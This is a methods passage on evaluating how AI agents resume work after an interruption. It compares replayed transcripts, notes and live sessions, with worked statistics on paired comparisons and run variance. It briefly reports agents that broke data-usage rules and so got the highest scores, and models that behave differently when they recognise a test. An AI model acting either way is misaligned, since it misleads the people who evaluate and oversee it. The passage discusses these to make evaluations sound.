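The tester should also check that the agent received the intended notes. An agent given the wrong notes can open the real ones if they are still among the files. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a robot study that replaced the model's memory and confirmed, in all 2,400 trials with a substitution, that the replacement was still there when the robot made its decision.

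### The live session against the replayed transcript

If agents reliably do better in the live session than with the replayed transcript, something outside the replayed text must have helped them. This conclusion holds only if both arms use the same model version, temperature, tools and standing instructions, and get the same private reasoning. The most direct check is to save the complete input to the first model call in each arm and compare the two.

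Private reasoning is the easiest thing to mismatch between the two arms of a test. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, replayed an agent's history with and without an early exchange in which the agent had written a plan. The two histories were identical before the plan, and the distance between the model's activations there was below 10⁻⁸. In another run, they removed earlier reasoning from only one history, and the distance was about 0.02 even before the plan. So a tester has to include the reasoning in both arms or remove it from both.

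Removing the reasoning from both arms makes the comparison fair but tests a weaker agent. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) points out that reasoning can contain intermediate results and constraint checks that appear nowhere else. If the provider doesn't let the tester pass the reasoning back to the model, a difference between the arms may come from that reasoning alone.

The live session can also have less information than the replay if the server has discarded part of the prefix cache. According to *PACE* (2026), resending the whole transcript silently restores what the server discarded, whereas the paper's own system keeps a session open, so the losses persist. Replaying the transcript could then improve the agent's performance, and the negative difference would still be evidence of state outside the text.

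The missing state may also be in the tools. An agent that runs Python code can leave variables in memory that neither the transcript nor the files preserve. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) reports that keeping such variables after a cut-off reduced missing-variable errors from 6.2 per run to none, though it closed only about 17 per cent of the gap in quality. The tester can separate the effect of the tools from that of the model's session by adding a version of the test that replays the transcript but keeps the old tool processes running.

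The tester can look for a difference by sampling many next actions from each arm at the checkpoint, which takes less compute than full runs. The noise-corrected distance that Min and colleagues used for summaries would work here too. With an open-weight model, the tester can also compare activations directly, as Mehta and Datta did.

Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that no other state exists. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) notes that an interval containing zero doesn't establish the absence of an effect. The agent may also have no use for private state in the task, which is why the forked-dialogue test by Baldelli and colleagues requires it to keep a secret.

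### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs 200 tasks once in each of five arms, leaving out the live session and the fresh restart.

| Arm | Tasks solved | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | 120 | 60 |
| Transcript replayed | 112 | 56 |
| Notes only | 100 | 50 |
| Environment only | 70 | 35 |
| Wrong notes | 58 | 29 |

The differences are:

- Uninterrupted − replayed = 60 − 56 = 4 points
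- Replayed − notes = 56 − 50 = 6 points
- Notes − environment = 50 − 35 = 15 points
- Wrong notes − environment = 29 − 35 = −6 points
- Notes − wrong notes = 50 − 29 = 21 points

The last figure combines a 15-point gain from the right notes with a 6-point loss from the wrong ones. A tester who compared only right and wrong notes would credit the right notes with all 21 points. Compared with agents that had only the files, agents with notes solved 30 more tasks and agents with the transcript solved 42 more, so the notes provided about 71 per cent of the transcript's benefit.

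The four-point loss with the replayed transcript covers both the stop and the rebuilding of the session, and only the missing live arm could separate them. It may also be chance. Suppose the same 200 tasks divide like this:

| | Solved with the replay | Not solved with the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Solved uninterrupted | 100 | 20 |
| Not solved uninterrupted | 12 | 68 |

Only the 32 tasks with different outcomes bear on which arm is better. If the arms were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction, is

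p = 2 × P(X ≥ 20), where X ~ Binomial(32, ½),

which is about 0.22. So equally good arms would produce a gap this large more than a fifth of the time. With 32 such tasks, the split would have to be at least 23 to 9 to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The size of the uncertainty follows from the same counts. With b = 20, c = 12 and N = 200, the variance of the difference per task is

V = (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² = 0.16 − 0.0016 = 0.1584.

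The standard error is √(V/N), or 2.8 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. The result is compatible with either no loss or a loss of nine points.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference δ at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent probability:

N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

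For δ = 0.04, this is about 780 tasks, nearly four times as many as the tester ran.

Reports need to include the paired counts, because the same totals can give different p-values. If the agent had solved eight tasks only without the interruption and none only with the replay, the difference would still be four points, but p would be about 0.008. The 15-point benefit of the notes, however, would be significant at the 5 per cent level for any pairing that fits the totals. A tester who makes several comparisons should choose them in advance and use a stricter threshold for each.

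### How much identical runs differ

Two identical arms would also produce different outcomes on many tasks. In Min and colleagues' study, the outcome changed on 17 per cent of tasks when MiniMax-M3 repeated them with its full history, and in the invented example it changed on 16 per cent. Running the uninterrupted arm twice measures how often outcomes change without an interruption, and is probably the most useful control to add.

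Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation on a larger scale. They ran three models with two agent programs ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperatures, for 60,000 task runs. The best and worst of ten passes with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences on the server could still change a word. Two runs of one task began with the same 93 tokens, then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". They searched different places, and only one fixed the bug.

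Setting the temperature to zero can also change the behaviour of the agent being tested. With one program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero. Neither program compacted its context, so the study did not test whether compaction adds more variation.

More runs and more tasks reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between answers to the same question from the variation between questions. Applied to a difference between two arms, with K runs per task in each arm,

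SE² = (V_task + V_run / K) / N.

V_run is the variance from repeated runs of the same task, and V_task is the variance in the true effect from one task to another. If all of the 0.1584 variance in the example came from repeated runs, six runs per task would reduce the standard error from 2.8 to about 1.1 points. If half came from differences between tasks, the standard error would fall only to 2.1 points. Wang finds that variation between runs is usually larger than variation between tasks, so repeating the same tasks is often worthwhile.

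A stable average can hide variation between runs on individual test cases. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs under identical conditions whose overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

A test that uses a single task can require a very large number of runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent program and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A tester should also run the arms in random order. If every live session ran on Monday and every replay on Tuesday, a change on the provider's servers could look like a memory effect.

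### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Completion | The task's own checker, applied to the final state |
| First correct action | Actions taken before one from a list of acceptable next steps |
| Repeated work | Finished actions that the agent does again when nothing has changed |
| Violated decisions | Later actions that break a decision recorded before the checkpoint |
| Duplicate side effects | Repeated emails, payments and similar effects in an outside record |
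| Cost to success | The cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes |

Measuring only task completion can miss serious damage. *SecondChance* starts agents from a point just after a mistake, and in AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's checker had left the mistake in place, including some with a duplicate payment. Conversely, when Llama-3.3-70B received repair guidance on 18 customer-service cases with a known fix, it corrected the error in 10 but never met every requirement for a full recovery.

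Violating a decision can even raise an agent's score. In 10 of the 312 main runs by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the agent broke the rules on how to use the data, and those ten runs included the seven highest scores. The wrong-notes agents in the example could likewise finish more tasks by ignoring a restriction.

The tester should count the tokens used to write the notes in the total needed to reach success. Money alone is a poor measure, because with Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's agents, the same job on the same model cost between $0.08 and $1.86 at list prices, depending mostly on how much of the prompt came from the cache. A live session may be cheaper than a replay only because its cache hasn't expired, so the tester should report cached and uncached tokens separately.

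### Recovery time and failed runs

Averaging recovery time over successful runs can make a worse arm look faster. Suppose each arm has 100 runs with a limit of 20 actions. With the transcript, 60 agents recover after two actions, 30 after eight, and 10 never do. With notes, 60 recover after two actions and the other 40 never do. The average time among successful runs is

(60 × 2 + 30 × 8) / 90 = 4 actions with the transcript,

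(60 × 2) / 60 = 2 actions with notes.

The notes look twice as good because the 30 slow recoveries became failures, which the average excludes. If each failure counts as the full 20 actions, the averages are 5.6 with the transcript and 9.2 with notes. But these averages depend on the 20-action limit, so it is better to report the share of runs that had recovered after each number of actions. Both arms reach 60 per cent after two actions, and by eight actions the transcript arm has reached 90 per cent while the notes arm is still at 60.

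Comparing only the tasks that both arms solve avoids this mistake, but it tells us only about the easier tasks.

The number of actions per success can also fall because agents give up early. If the 40 failed agents with notes stopped after one action each, that arm would use 160 actions for 60 successes, or 2.7 per success, compared with 6.2 for the transcript arm. *SecondChance* reports costs beside outcomes for this reason. It also calculates recovery rates over all scheduled runs, so crashed runs still count.

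### Other threats and their controls

The resume message may remind the agent of its earlier work. "Continue" reveals very little, while "run the remaining tests and remember the broken one" supplies what the agent should have to recall. In the test of surviving Python variables, telling the agent which variables still existed cut its rate of restarting work after the cut-off from 0.86 to 0.31 per turn, but didn't change the final quality. A test can control for this by using the same neutral sentence in every resumed arm and adding a version of the uninterrupted arm that receives that sentence without a stop.

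The files may contain information the tester didn't intend to pass on, such as the agent's own notes, a list of recent commands or comments about what remains to be done. The tester should remove these from every copy, unless they are part of the environment under test. Scoring the files at the checkpoint, before any agent continues, shows how many tasks were already complete. In KC and Budathoki's handoff study, a third of the tasks were complete at that point.

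Action budgets are hard to equalise across arms. If the agent used 20 of its 40 actions before the checkpoint, a restarted agent with 20 actions has to do the whole task in half the usual allowance. If it gets 40, the total including the actions before the checkpoint is 60, compared with 40 for the uninterrupted agent. The tester can give every arm 40 further actions and report the success rate after each action, so that readers can apply either limit. Token limits need the same treatment, because the replayed transcript is longer than the notes. The tester can check whether that extra length matters by padding the notes with filler to match the transcript.

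Some tasks don't need the history. In the invented example, agents solved 70 of the 200 tasks from the files alone. Removing those 70 afterwards would make the history look more useful than it is, because some of the successes were luck, and the remaining tasks would include too many on which the environment-only agents had been unlucky. Li and colleagues screened the HSC-Bench tasks beforehand, and a tester can do the same with separate runs. Including decisions that leave no trace in the files, such as the one about the broken test, also helps.

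An automated judge may favour one arm. In the phone study by Wolter and colleagues, topic labels showed 38 of 39 people returning to their old topic after the interruption, but a stricter judge model counted only 33. The labelling program kept the current label unless the subject changed, so it was biased towards continuity. Code should check whatever it can, such as the files and the mailbox. For the rest, the tester should hide the arm from the judge and compare its verdicts with those of people, as *IHBench* did, but separately for each arm. *SecondChance* also uses a fixed version of the judge and its scoring guide, rechecks unsupported verdicts and leaves the remaining disputes to the researchers.

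Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully. If this happens equally in every arm, the comparisons may still be fair but may not predict ordinary use. It is a bigger problem if one arm makes the test easier to recognise, and the wrong notes are the most likely to do so because they don't match the files. The tester should use realistic names and stopping points, and look for mentions of a test in the agents' reasoning. The tester can also have a separate model read the starting contexts and guess which ones come from a test. If it picks out the wrong-notes arm far more often than the others, the tester should rewrite those notes. These checks can't rule out recognition that leaves no sign in the text.

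### What a report must disclose

A reader should be able to work out what every agent received and repeat the calculations. That requires:

- the exact model, its settings, the dates of the runs, and the version of the agent program
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the number of tasks dropped, with reasons
- the full resume message and the notes, including who wrote them and where the wrong notes came from
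- whether each arm received the earlier private reasoning, or that the tester couldn't tell
- which files, tool processes and caches survived in each arm
- the number of runs per task, their order, and the disagreement between identical runs
- paired counts and intervals for every comparison, with those chosen in advance marked as such
- results for all scheduled runs, including crashes and refusals
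- the budget in each arm, and the total cost, including failed runs and the writing of notes
- the judge's instructions and its agreement with people in each arm
- the saved contexts, action logs and outside records of side effects, with private data removed
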